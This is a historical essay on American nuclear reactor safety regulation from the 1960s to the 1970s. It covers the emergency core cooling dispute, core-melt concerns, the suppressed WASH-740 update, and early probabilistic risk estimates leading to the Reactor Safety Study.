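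In the second half of the 1960s, General Electric made the most damaging criticism, which was that the AEC's list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. Reviewers had tended to assume that a plant that could survive the largest break could survive smaller ones, but this is not always true. A large break empties the vessel but also removes the pressure, so low-pressure, high-flow pumps can refill it. After a small break, the pressure may stay too high for those pumps to add water, and the core then depends on smaller high-pressure pumps. A small-break accident may also last for hours instead of minutes, which gives operators time to fix the problem or to misunderstand it and make it worse.

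The AEC widened its analysis, and by 1971 its staff described the basis for emergency cooling as a whole spectrum of pipe breaks. Beck's answer about independent layers also had some force, since a containment does not depend on how the fuel came to melt. But the layers could only limit the damage if a small mishap escalated. Finding out which mishaps were likely to escalate required tracing how ordinary faults and human errors combined, and an analysis that began with a broken pipe and allowed one further failure was badly suited to that.

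## 1966 to 1974: Larger reactors, core melt and the dispute over emergency cooling

Several layers of protection are better than one only if the failure of one leaves the next intact. In mid-1965 the Safeguards Committee began to doubt that this condition still held, because reactors were quickly becoming much larger.

General Electric had started the rush in 1963 by offering a New Jersey utility a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek for a fixed price of $66 million. The company expected to lose money on the plant but hoped to create a market. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC issued construction permits between 1963 and 1969 for 38 reactors larger than Oyster Creek, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts of electricity. Operating experience still came from units of about 200 megawatts or less.

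### What size did to the containment

The committee first worried that the reactor vessel might break. When it reviewed the 715-megawatt Dresden II reactor in Illinois in 1965, a General Electric representative conceded that the containment would not hold if the vessel broke completely. That November the committee told the AEC that such a break was very unlikely, but that large reactors near cities should be able to cope with one. A vessel manufacturer replied that the industry had reduced the possibility "to zero". The AEC tightened its standards for making and inspecting vessels. By 1968 the committee was pleased with the progress on both, but it saw much less progress on designs that could survive a burst vessel.

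Melted fuel was a harder problem, and the 1955 decay-heat formula shows why. Adding up the heat from one second after shutdown to time t gives a total of:

E = 0.0875 × P₀ × t^0.8

A reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat releases about 2.3 million megajoules of decay heat in the first day after shutdown. Heating 100 tons of uranium oxide from room temperature and melting it takes about 140,000 megajoules, or 6% of that. If no water carries the rest away, much of it goes into whatever the fuel is touching.

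A small core has as much surplus heat per ton of fuel as a large one, but loses it more easily. If melted fuel collects in a pool, the heat it produces grows with the pool's volume, and so with the reactor's power P. If the pool keeps the same shape, the surface through which the heat escapes grows only with P^(2/3). The heat passing through each square meter therefore grows with P^(1/3), and is about 2.3 times higher for a 3,000-megawatt reactor than for the 250-megawatt example of 1955. Manufacturers had also not enlarged containment buildings in proportion to the reactors, which left less room for steam and gas.

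Reviewers feared that the fuel would melt through the vessel and then through the thick concrete floor of the containment building. Someone joked that it would keep going until it reached China, and the accident became known as the China syndrome. The building might also fail before the fuel melted through the floor. Melted fuel falling into water could cause a steam explosion, and the zirconium cladding reacts with steam at high temperatures, releasing more heat as well as hydrogen, which can explode.

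Suppose, using invented figures, that a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, that emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and that the containment fails, for unrelated reasons, in one accident in 100. A large release then happens once in 10 million reactor-years. If a melted core always breaks open the containment, a large release happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, or 100 times as often. The containment still holds the steam from a broken pipe when the cooling works, but it gives no separate protection when the cooling fails.

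### Dresden III and Indian Point II

Core melt came up in two reviews that nobody expected to be difficult. Dresden III would be a copy of Dresden II, which was already under construction, and Indian Point II would stand next to an existing reactor. Theos Thompson, an MIT professor on the Safeguards Committee, predicted "a very easy time" with Dresden III. But in June 1966 members asked General Electric and the utility what a melted core would do to the plant, and neither had a satisfactory answer. The committee postponed both decisions.

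Walker writes that General Electric offered no way to deal with a core once it had melted. It agreed to add a core-flooding system at both Dresden II and Dresden III, alongside the spray and injection systems it had already planned. Westinghouse, which was designing Indian Point II, proposed a "core catcher", a water-cooled structure to intercept and solidify fuel that had melted through the vessel. But Westinghouse did not consider the device proven, and relied mainly on two independent core-flooding systems.

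The committee's members disagreed about whether this was enough. They compromised by approving both reactors and preparing a letter to the AEC. The committee's chairman, David Okrent, and two colleagues wrote the August draft. They acknowledged that a core melt was improbable, but asked the AEC to develop designs that could withstand one even if emergency cooling failed, and to make the cooling more reliable. They wanted both efforts well advanced within two years.

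On September 8 the commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter. Some members of the public were already opposing Indian Point II, and Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, feared that the letter could harm the industry. He offered to set up a task force instead. Several committee members protested that they had approved the two reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out. The committee gave way, partly because it liked the idea of a task force and partly because it didn't want to look hostile to reactor development. The 1957 reforms had made its reports on individual applications public, but the letter was a general warning and stayed private.

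### Preventing a melt instead of containing it

General Electric asked the AEC to accept more emergency cooling in place of stronger containments. Wellock explains that the company wanted to make the cooling so redundant that containment designers could assume it would prevent major damage to the core. The company considered a melted core credible only in a natural disaster. Some members of the Safeguards Committee instead wanted safety systems of different kinds and an even stronger containment.

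General Electric had a good argument for relying on cooling. Cooling that works protects the cladding, the vessel and the building, while a building that survives a melted core only limits the damage, and nobody yet knew how to design such a building for a large reactor. But Clifford Beck replied that lines of defense should differ in kind, and his point applied even if the company was right about how reliable each pump was.

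The AEC turned General Electric down, but its task force mostly sided with the industry on the larger question of whether a reactor had to withstand a melted core. The chairman, William Ergen, was a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge and a former member of the Safeguards Committee. Six of the other members came from industry and five from national laboratories and nonprofit institutes. Ergen warned in December 1966 that this membership might make the report too optimistic. He and a minority of the members considered dissenting because many of the conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact", but they settled for changes to the text.

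The AEC had asked for the report in about two months but published it after a year, in October 1967. The task force wrote that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, nobody could be certain that existing containments would hold. Melted fuel might get through within a few hours to a few days. This was the first official public admission of the problem. The task force nevertheless concluded that the AEC could place "sufficient reliance" on existing types of emergency cooling. It recommended more research and higher quality standards for the pipes, pumps and valves of the main cooling system. It suggested only a small research effort on designs that could handle a melted core.

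The AEC issued a press release that did not reveal the report's findings. Its licensing staff thought the task force had been too optimistic about emergency cooling, because existing tests did not cover the conditions of a real accident. In February 1968 the Safeguards Committee complained that the report offered little on new designs, which the committee had asked for in its withheld letter. Meanwhile, the AEC changed the purpose of LOFT, its planned test reactor, from letting a core melt to testing whether emergency cooling could prevent a meltdown.

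Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory, later wrote that safety had become "probabilistic". In his account, the AEC had previously counted on the containment to hold in every case, so that even the worst accident would do no harm outside. Now it had to admit that a disaster was possible and argue that it was very unlikely. The AEC still had no usable probabilities to support that argument.

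### Writing the decision into the design criteria

The AEC was also writing its General Design Criteria, a list of what every reactor design had to achieve. It had started the list because companies complained that they did not know what the agency wanted. In December 1964 a licensing board had embarrassed the staff by demanding more technical detail about Oyster Creek than the staff had ever required before construction.

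The version that the AEC published for comment in November 1965 had 27 broad criteria. One, for example, required a plant's essential structures to withstand the worst earthquakes, floods and winds expected at the site, without specifying how. The criteria also required that the containment not be breached even if emergency cooling failed completely.

By July 1967 the list had grown to 70. Many of the new criteria dealt with vessel failure and loss of coolant, and one required two separate emergency cooling systems, each able to do the whole job. The Safeguards Committee worried most about an accident in which emergency cooling failed, and had pressed for a rule that the containment must prevent a large release even then. Nobody had a design that could meet this rule, so the AEC dropped it and published a requirement that companies could meet, a "substantial margin" in case the cooling failed.

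Industry had complained little about the first draft. This time the Atomic Industrial Forum (the industry's trade association) and Westinghouse each proposed changes to 68 of the 70 criteria, mostly because the wording was vague. Words such as "appropriate" let the staff decide later what the words meant. Stephen Hanauer, then a member of the Safeguards Committee, called the criteria "pious platitudes" but saw no great harm in them.

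The AEC issued 55 criteria for its regulations in February 1971. After a long argument, the staff accepted the committee's view that a plant needed two transmission lines for outside power. The AEC left out sabotage and failures that could disable redundant systems all at once, because it did not think it had worked out how to handle them, but it warned applicants that they still had to consider both. The criteria require a containment to have a margin for the extra heat of chemical reactions if emergency cooling works poorly, but they do not require it to survive a melted core.

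### Water that never reached the core

The AEC now depended on emergency cooling that nobody had tested in a realistic accident. LOFT was supposed to provide that test, but its contractor managed the project badly, the AEC changed the design to suit the new purpose, and strict quality standards slowed construction. By early 1970 the agency expected the main tests in late 1974. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, also moved safety research funds to the breeder reactor, which the commissioners and Congress were pressing him to develop. Spending on research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million. The government's budget office had asked why safety research should cost more each year when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe.

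In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small preliminary "semiscale" tests. They heated a model core nine inches long with electricity, opened a break in the pipe loop so that the hot water rushed out, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the injected water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

The model differed from a real reactor in ways that made the water more likely to miss the core. A real core is 144 inches long, and real plants have two to four cooling loops instead of the model's one, which give the water other ways to reach the core. The tests therefore did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant. But researchers had expected the water to reach the model's core, so the tests did show that the AEC's method of predicting emergency cooling performance was unreliable. One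 scientist on the project still thought they could flood a real core, but said, "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have."

Experiments at Oak Ridge also cast doubt on manufacturers' claim that cladding would survive if it stayed below 2,700°F. The researchers found that it became significantly brittle after only two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Brittle cladding can shatter, and the core may then collapse into a heap that water can't cool. They also found that overheated fuel rods could swell by more than 100%, compared with the industry's maximum of 60%, and block the flow of water between them.

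Harold Price, who still headed the AEC's regulatory staff, assigned Hanauer, by then his technical adviser, and a group of senior staff to the problem. Hanauer found that the researchers had taken the test equipment apart to build a better version, and there was no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve people working on the tests in Idaho were about to lose their jobs.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and did not even tell Congress's Joint Committee, which learned of them when two members visited Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story on May 26, 1971. In June, before Hanauer's group had finished its work, the commissioners issued interim limits on how hot the fuel could get in an accident. They wanted to avoid delaying dozens of plants and to have an answer ready for the Joint Committee's upcoming hearings and for the licensing boards, which were sure to ask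 about cooling. Walker concludes that the AEC damaged its credibility and gained little by treating a technical question as a public relations problem.

The interim limits did reflect the test results. Companies had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying, a quarter to a third of the total, would be lost. Some plants could meet the limits only by running at lower power, since a core that produces less heat is easier to cool. Early estimates put the power reduction at 7 or 8% for two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida and 2% for Indian Point II.

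### The hearings and the final limits

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, said in July 1971 that emergency cooling was likely to fail and called for a halt to new operating licenses. Its critique was more alarming than the evidence justified, but researchers at Oak Ridge privately shared some of its doubts about the AEC's limits. In December the licensing board for Indian Point II said it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant a license.

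Instead of arguing the same question at every plant, the AEC opened a national hearing on the limits in January 1972. Wellock reports that opponents accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it. The hearing lasted until July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. In December the commissioners adopted final limits, which are somewhat stricter:

| What the company must calculate | Interim limit, June 1971 | Final limit, December 1973 |
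|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Damage to the cladding | Must cool before it becomes brittle | Oxidation of no more than 17% of its thickness at any point |
| Reaction of cladding with water or steam | No more than 1% of the cladding | No more than 1% of the hydrogen that all the cladding around the fuel could produce |

The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the plant must be able to remove decay heat for as long as necessary. Companies still had to assume that the water injected while the reactor emptied would be lost, and add 20% to the standard figures for decay heat.

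Based on the Oak Ridge results, cladding would become brittle in about five minutes at 2,300°F and eight minutes at 2,200°F, if embrittlement speeds up with temperature as chemical reactions usually do. Lowering the limit by 100 degrees therefore added about three minutes. Limiting oxidation was probably the greater improvement, because oxidation depends on time as well as temperature, and cladding can become brittle at 1,950°F if it stays there long enough.

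Any engineer could now check a company's calculation against definite numbers, which had never been possible under the "reasonable assurance" test. But the numbers applied only to assumed accidents in which the equipment started, apart from one assumed failure. They did not limit how often the equipment could fail to start, and the accuracy of a company's result depended on its computer model. Walker notes that the questions about cooling were eventually answered, but the AEC had licensed many of the plants before then.

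### Caseload, delays and backfits

Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. Each employee therefore had almost five times as much work. The average construction permit review lengthened from about one year to more than 18 months. One utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition".

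Companies objected even more to backfits, which are changes that the regulator requires in a plant already approved or built. In April 1968 General Electric told the commissioners that such changes had cost it $40 million at six plants. At Oyster Creek, they had cost $10 million, or 15% of the plant's fixed price. In March 1970 the AEC adopted a rule that its staff could require a backfit only if they proved it would provide "substantial, additional protection". The Safeguards Committee worried that the rule would discourage the staff from asking for important changes.

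The industry was right that the AEC's demands kept changing. The AEC required another cooling system for Dresden III even though it had recently approved a reactor of the same design. A company with a fixed-price contract cannot easily pay for a requirement added two years after signing.

Manufacturers and utilities had chosen to build larger reactors, and the increase in size raised most of the new questions about melted fuel and cooling. Utilities were also having trouble with larger coal plants, which the AEC did not regulate. Some of the delays were the builders' own fault. During tests at Oyster Creek in 1967, workers found a leak in the reactor vessel. Inspectors eventually found cracks in 123 of the 137 short steel tubes that held the control-rod housings, and defects in all 137 welds joining the tubes to the housings. Repairs, further defects and more inspections delayed the operating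 license until 1969.

The AEC still bears part of the blame. The Safeguards Committee had been asking for more useful safety research since at least 1962, but the AEC had not treated it as urgent. The agency was also granting construction permits before it had answers to the main safety questions, so research was likely to reveal problems after construction had begun, when fixing them required backfits. Faster research or slower growth would have reduced the number of surprises, but the AEC was under strong pressure to keep approving reactors.

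### The end of the AEC

Officials had long expected that regulation would eventually need its own agency. In 1963 Commissioner James Ramey thought this would happen within ten years, and in 1966 he thought it might take five to ten more. By 1970 Seaborg and Price remarked that the AEC had been saying "in five or ten years" since 1955. The AEC's lawyer, Joseph Hennessey, told the commissioners in 1968 that a separate agency would be more objective, but that it would burden the development programs and make informal consultation harder. The commissioners instead set up a panel to hear some appeals against licensing decisions.

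The cooling dispute made that position much harder to defend. The regulatory staff needed test results, but Shaw's division controlled the research money and preferred to spend it on the breeder. When the tests went badly, the commissioners, who were also promoting nuclear power, decided how much to tell the public. A federal court had also ruled in 1971 that the AEC was not adequately considering environmental hazards. By 1972 even members of the Joint Committee, which had protected the agency for years, were interested in breaking it up.

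Safety was one reason to break up the AEC, but the White House and members of Congress also wanted to bring the government's scattered energy programs together. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and the AEC closed the following January. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's weapons and reactor development, and the NRC took over licensing. The act also gave the NRC its own research office, so that regulators could pay for safety tests without competing with the breeder reactor program for money.

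## 1957 to 1971: Accident probabilities that nobody could defend

Long before Congress broke up the AEC, the agency tried several times to estimate the probability of a disaster. The Price-Anderson insurance bill prompted the first attempt. Congress's Joint Committee wanted to know how likely a major accident was and how much damage it could do, and the AEC gave the question to Brookhaven National Laboratory. The AEC published Brookhaven's answer in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740).

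### The worst case of 1957

The Brookhaven scientists imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an antinuclear newsletter, they put it 30 miles upwind of a major city. In the worst of their three cases, the reactor lost its coolant, the emergency cooling and containment failed, and the weather was highly unfavorable. They calculated that this accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

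As at Hanford, they could estimate the harm from pessimistic assumptions but had no similar way to estimate the probability, so they asked experts for their opinions. Walker gives the range as one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. Wellock puts the estimate at around one in a million.

The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 10,000. If every such accident did the full $7 billion of damage, the average loss per reactor would be between $7 and $70,000 a year, and an insurer could hardly set a premium from that range. The scientists wrote that there was no "dependable statistical basis" for a figure, and the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" exactly how low the probability was.

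The study had little effect on the insurance bill, which Congress passed with little debate. But opponents of nuclear power quoted the death toll for years, usually without the caveats. Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the AEC, called the report an "albatross around our necks".

### A revision that made matters worse

In 1964 Representative Chet Holifield, a member of the Joint Committee, asked the AEC almost in passing to update the study before Congress decided whether to extend the insurance law. Commissioner James Ramey agreed. Clifford Beck took charge for the AEC, and Kenneth Downes again led the work at Brookhaven. Some AEC officials expected better results this time, because engineers had improved containments and emergency equipment and had seven more years of experience.

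But reactors had grown. Downes's team assumed a plant of 1,000 electrical megawatts, which would hold about six times as much radioactive material as the 1957 reactor. They also assumed that its core melted, its safety equipment failed and its containment had a large hole. One estimate was 45,000 deaths. Under the AEC's siting formula, a reactor with six times the output exposes about 11 times the area to any given dose, which roughly accounts for a death toll 13 times the 1957 estimate. The team also estimated $17 billion in damage and contamination over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

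AEC officials wanted Brookhaven to account for the new safety equipment. Downes replied that his job was to find the worst accident "that cannot be shown false", and nobody could show that a hole in the containment was impossible. His team also declined to estimate the probability. David Okrent, who represented the Safeguards Committee, complained that his colleagues seemed to hope another group would supply optimistic probabilities.

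Beck also turned to the Planning Research Corporation, which examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation at American reactors of various types. It concluded with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. When a record of N reactor-years contains no accidents, the 95% upper bound is about 3/N, which here is 3/1,500, or 1/500. The company believed the true figure was lower but didn't have enough data to say by how much.

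A second estimate combined expert judgment, some failure data and diagrams of how a plant's systems were connected. It gave a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. The table shows what the estimates would mean for 1,000 reactors, which planners then thought the country might build.

| Estimate | Chance per reactor per year | Average time between accidents at 1,000 reactors |
|---|---|---|
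| Expert opinion, 1957 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | 100 years to 1 million years |
| Operating record, 1965 | At most 1 in 500 | At least 6 months |
| Judgment and diagrams, 1965 | 1 in 10⁸ to 1 in 10¹⁶ | 100,000 years to 10 trillion years |

The two estimates from 1965 differed by a factor of at least 200,000, though they do not contradict each other, because the operating record gave only an upper limit. Wellock reports that the AEC's regulatory staff concluded the estimates were useless. He points out that even at the pessimistic end of the second estimate, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one accident.

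Justifying a figure as low as 10⁻¹⁶ also requires near-certainty that the analysts have overlooked nothing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they missed a type of accident that happens once in 10,000 reactor-years. That possibility alone adds one in a million to the probability, which is ten billion times the calculated figure. Beck had reason to suspect such gaps. His own draft noted hundreds of minor incidents in the previous seven years, including several in which cracks or corrosion in vessels, pipes, valves and control rods could have led to a serious accident.

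### The report that did not officially exist

The AEC also feared that if it published the results, opponents of nuclear power would quote the death toll. Officials were especially worried about the coal industry, which was campaigning against government help for nuclear power. But if the AEC assumed that the safety equipment worked, the estimated damage outside the plant would be so small that government insurance would look unnecessary.

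Beck showed the drafts to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum. The committee's chairman, Harold Vann, recommended that the AEC send Congress only a brief statement. Commissioner John Palfrey disagreed. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities while defending the insurance law, which in effect told the public that the risk was small enough for large populations to bear but too large for the companies. He warned that withholding the study would make this look even worse.

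Palfrey eventually gave way. In June 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. He wrote that major accidents were "still more remote" than in 1957 but could do more damage, and he gave no figures. Holifield had already approved a draft of the letter. Ramey persuaded the editors of the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to print anything about the study. When David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against the Bodega Bay reactor, asked for a copy, Palfrey told him that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". This was true only in that the AEC had never finished its drafts of the study. That October Pesonen accused the agency in *The Nation* of suppressing the study.

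Walker thinks the AEC had sound reasons to fear that opponents would misuse the figures, and that scientists lost no vital knowledge about safety. But he calls the decision inept as well as ill-advised, because people across the industry and among its opponents knew that Brookhaven had done the work.

The AEC spent years refusing requests for the study. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska was harder to turn away, so although the AEC refused to give him the drafts, it promised a new study. In early 1971 it decided that the new study should include probabilities. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue, and the AEC's leaders concluded that they had to release the old drafts. Explaining a worst-case estimate to the public would have been hard in 1965. By 1973 the AEC also had to explain why it had hidden the estimate for eight years, and the dispute over emergency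 cooling had already damaged its credibility.

### Farmer's curve and Starr's comparison

Farmer, the British critic of assumed accidents, proposed basing regulation on probabilities while the AEC was avoiding them. He drew a graph with the amount of iodine-131 released in an accident on one axis and the probability of the accident on the other. A line across the graph marked the limit, which he based on international standards for the health effects of iodine-131. A designer would plot a range of possible accidents and change the plant if any fell above the line.

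If C is the size of the release, such a limit can take the form:

p(C) = k / C^a

where p is the highest acceptable probability, k sets the overall strictness and a sets how steeply the line falls. When a is 1, a release ten times larger must be ten times rarer, so large and small accidents may do the same average harm. Farmer thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the line to make large releases rarer still. If a were 1.5, for example, a release ten times larger would have to be about 32 times rarer.

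The graph was an improvement on a list of assumed accidents because it put likely small releases and unlikely large ones on the same scale. Ian Wall of General Electric used it in a method for choosing reactor sites. But a limit on the probability of each accident does not limit their total probability. If a hundred different accidents each happen once in a million reactor-years, one of them will happen about once in 10,000 reactor-years. A designer also had to know an accident's probability to place it on the graph, and the AEC had failed to find those probabilities.

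In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a way to set the limit. He had previously run Atomics International, a reactor company, and in 1963 had claimed that a nuclear plant might be 150,000 times safer than the routine operation of a plant burning fossil fuel. Now he compared the risks and benefits of many technologies, using historical records of accidents and disease and insurance figures for the value of a life. He asked "How safe is safe enough?" and answered that society could look at the risks it already accepted. By his calculations, nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology.

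Starr had turned a vague legal phrase into a question that people could investigate, and his work helped start the field of risk analysis. But he compared counted deaths from cars and airplanes with reactor risks that came from estimates like those of 1965. The choice of estimate alone could make nuclear power look either more dangerous than driving or almost harmless. If each major accident killed 45,000 people and the yearly probability per reactor was at the upper limit of one in 500, a thousand reactors would kill an average of 90,000 people a year, more than died on American roads. At 10⁻⁸, they would kill about one person every two years. Neither figure is a serious forecast, since most accidents would do far less than the worst possible damage.

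Researchers later found that people judge risks by more than the average number of deaths, and that many distrusted the experts who did the calculations. Starr's question was harder to answer than he had expected, even for technologies with good records.

### One failed shutdown a year, or one in 400 trillion

In February 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Safeguards Committee, raised a problem that forced the AEC and the manufacturers to argue about an actual probability. Reactors regularly have transients, disturbances such as the loss of the pumps that supply water for making steam. Normally the control rods go in and stop the chain reaction, an emergency shutdown called a scram. If the rods failed to go in, the reactor could keep making heat from fission as well as decay heat. Engineers had sized the emergency cooling mainly for decay heat, which is only a few percent of full power.

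Epler estimated that each reactor had about one transient a year and that the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 times. If the country built 1,000 reactors, the result would be:

1 transient per reactor per year × 1/1,000 × 1,000 reactors = 1 failed shutdown per year

A failed shutdown would not always melt the core, but Epler thought the industry had little protection if it did. The industry was not trying to design plants that could withstand a melted core, so public safety depended on the shutdown system.

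All four American reactor manufacturers argued that the accident was not credible, and General Electric put the probability at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about one in 400 trillion. Hanauer called General Electric's figure "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

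Epler had allowed for common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several safeguards, as an earthquake might have done at Bodega Bay. The chance that safeguards A and B both fail is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given that A has failed)

If the two are independent, the last term is P(B). But if an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect has disabled A, it may well have disabled B too, and the last term may be close to 1. This kind of failure had happened at a reactor in West Germany, where a shared manufacturing defect disabled the relays that triggered a shutdown.

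Suppose a shutdown system has several backup relays, any one of which can trigger a shutdown, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts. The table compares independent failures with a case in which one failure in 100 comes from a cause that disables all the relays.

| Number of relays | All failures independent | One failure in 100 has a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 90,000 |
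| 3 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 1 in 100,000 |

An analyst who leaves out shared causes can calculate a failure probability like General Electric's for a system of five ordinary relays. Including shared causes makes the calculated probability ten billion times higher, and the fourth and fifth relays then barely reduce it.

Epler was closer to the truth than General Electric. In 1978 the NRC staff used operating experience, including one possible failure of a shutdown system, to estimate that shutdown failed between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 attempts. That failure rate was 10 to 100 times lower than Epler had assumed, but billions of times higher than General Electric's figure. Epler may have underestimated the number of transients. Like the ACRS (1972), as the Safeguards Committee was formally called, he expected about one per reactor per year,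 but an NRC staff paper later put the average at about ten.

The industry and the regulators also disagreed about what counted as evidence. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization, wanted to count every test of part of the shutdown system's electrical equipment, which could mean 100 to 200 tests per reactor per year. The NRC staff replied that testing one channel did not count as testing the whole system, because the concern was that all the channels might fail together. Plants completed a full test only once a month. By the 3/N rule, showing that shutdown fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. That would take 150 reactor-years at 200 tests a year, but 2,500 reactor-years at 12 tests a year.

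### A target that nobody could check

The dispute led the AEC's staff to write down an informal numerical safety goal for the first time. They wanted at least 1,000 years, on average, between major accidents across a fleet of 1,000 reactors, which works out to one chance in a million (10⁻⁶) per reactor per year. Because many kinds of accident would contribute to the total, they limited each kind to a tenth of that, or 10⁻⁷. The AEC applied that figure to failed shutdowns in a 1973 report.

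The arithmetic limited the total as well as each accident, which addressed the weakness in Farmer's curve. But nobody could verify that a plant met the goal. By the 3/N rule, even a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have to run for 30,000 years without such an accident to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year.

Engineers could divide the target into smaller ones. With one transient a year, a shutdown system that failed once in 10,000 attempts and a second system that failed once in 1,000 would together meet a target of 10⁻⁷ a year, if they failed independently. Engineers could test both rates within a few years on a large fleet, but separate tests couldn't show that the failures were independent. They had to argue for that from the design, for example by showing that the two systems had different parts, power supplies and control signals. Meeting a numerical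 target therefore still depended partly on the kind of judgment the target was supposed to replace.

Experience could show that plants were missing the target, but not that they were meeting it. In 1978 the NRC's staff estimated that failed shutdowns with potentially serious consequences would occur about twice in 10,000 reactor-years, 2,000 times as often as the goal allowed. They recommended design changes and proposed relaxing the goal to 10⁻⁶. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, mocked the relaxation because the agency still had no objective way to measure whether plants met the goal. That criticism was fair, but the estimate had given the NRC a concrete reason to demand changes, which it would have lacked if it had accepted the manufacturers' claim that the accident was not credible. The dispute over shutdown systems lasted about 15 years.

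The AEC also relied on a probability to decide what to disclose. A law that took effect in 1970 required it to describe the environmental hazards of new plants. The AEC left out its most severe category, "Class 9" accidents, because it judged their probability to be about 10⁻⁸, too low to be credible. That was a hundred times lower than the goal its own staff had set for major accidents. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than the AEC's judgment as support. Meanwhile, consultants to the Safeguards Committee were urging the AEC to learn to model accidents itself with fault trees, diagrams that trace how the failures of individual parts combine.

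## 1972 to 1979: The Reactor Safety Study calculates the risk

When the AEC decided in early 1971 that its new accident study should include probabilities, it set aside about $200,000 and gave the job to a few members of its regulatory staff, who were busy with license applications and made no progress. In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who had accused General Electric of using fake probabilities, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to plan a more ambitious study. Rasmussen thought that faster computers, fault trees and growing data on equipment failures would let him calculate the chance of a disaster, though he warned that the result would lack precision. Wellock quotes Hanauer asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer still wanted to try, because a study of the damage alone would be another WASH-740, the worst-case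 report of 1957.

### Hopes and fears at the AEC

R. E. Hollingsworth, the AEC's general manager, hoped the new study would "bury" WASH-740. James Schlesinger, who had replaced Glenn Seaborg as chairman, expected it to show that existing designs were far more cautious than necessary. Commissioner James Ramey, who remembered how badly the 1965 revision had turned out, did not want Rasmussen to estimate the harm from accidents without first having convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. But Ramey also saw a chance for good publicity, and he had a section added comparing nuclear risks with those of cars, airplanes and elevators.

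Rasmussen won the commissioners over in late May 1973 with a rough estimate. He put the chance of a core melt with serious health effects at about one in a million per reactor-year, and the chance of a worst case with 1,400 early deaths at one in 10 billion. He had done little work on fault trees by then, and Wellock calls the estimate more judgment than method. That September Rasmussen told Congress's Joint Committee that he expected his report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The AEC also began saying in its environmental reviews that the study would cover the severe accidents those reviews had left out. The agency gave critics a good reason to distrust the result by announcing it before anyone had done the calculation.

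The study took three years, involved about 60 people and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen directed it part-time, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. Rasmussen reported to the commissioners and took no orders from the divisions that licensed or promoted reactors, but about ten members of the team were AEC employees, and the team did most of its work at AEC headquarters.

### From a broken pipe to a probability

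The team first planned to rely on fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the ballistic missile program. A fault tree works well for a single system, such as emergency cooling, but poorly for an accident in which several systems work or fail in turn. The final report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), explains that the team solved this problem by adding a second kind of diagram, the event tree.

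An event tree begins with something going wrong, such as a pipe break or the loss of outside power. The analyst estimates how often this happens and lists the systems that should respond, in order. At each system the tree splits into two branches, one where the system works and one where it fails. Six systems give up to 64 paths, though many drop out because, for example, electric pumps cannot run without power. The frequency of any path is:

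f(path) = f(start) × P₁ × P₂ × …

Here f(start) is how often the starting event happens, and each P is the probability that a system works or fails as the path requires, given what has already happened on that path.

The table follows two breaks through a very short event tree, using invented figures.

| | Large break | Small break |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks, per reactor per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
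| Emergency cooling fails when needed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| **Core melts, per reactor per year** | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Containment fails early | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| **Large release, per reactor per year** | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

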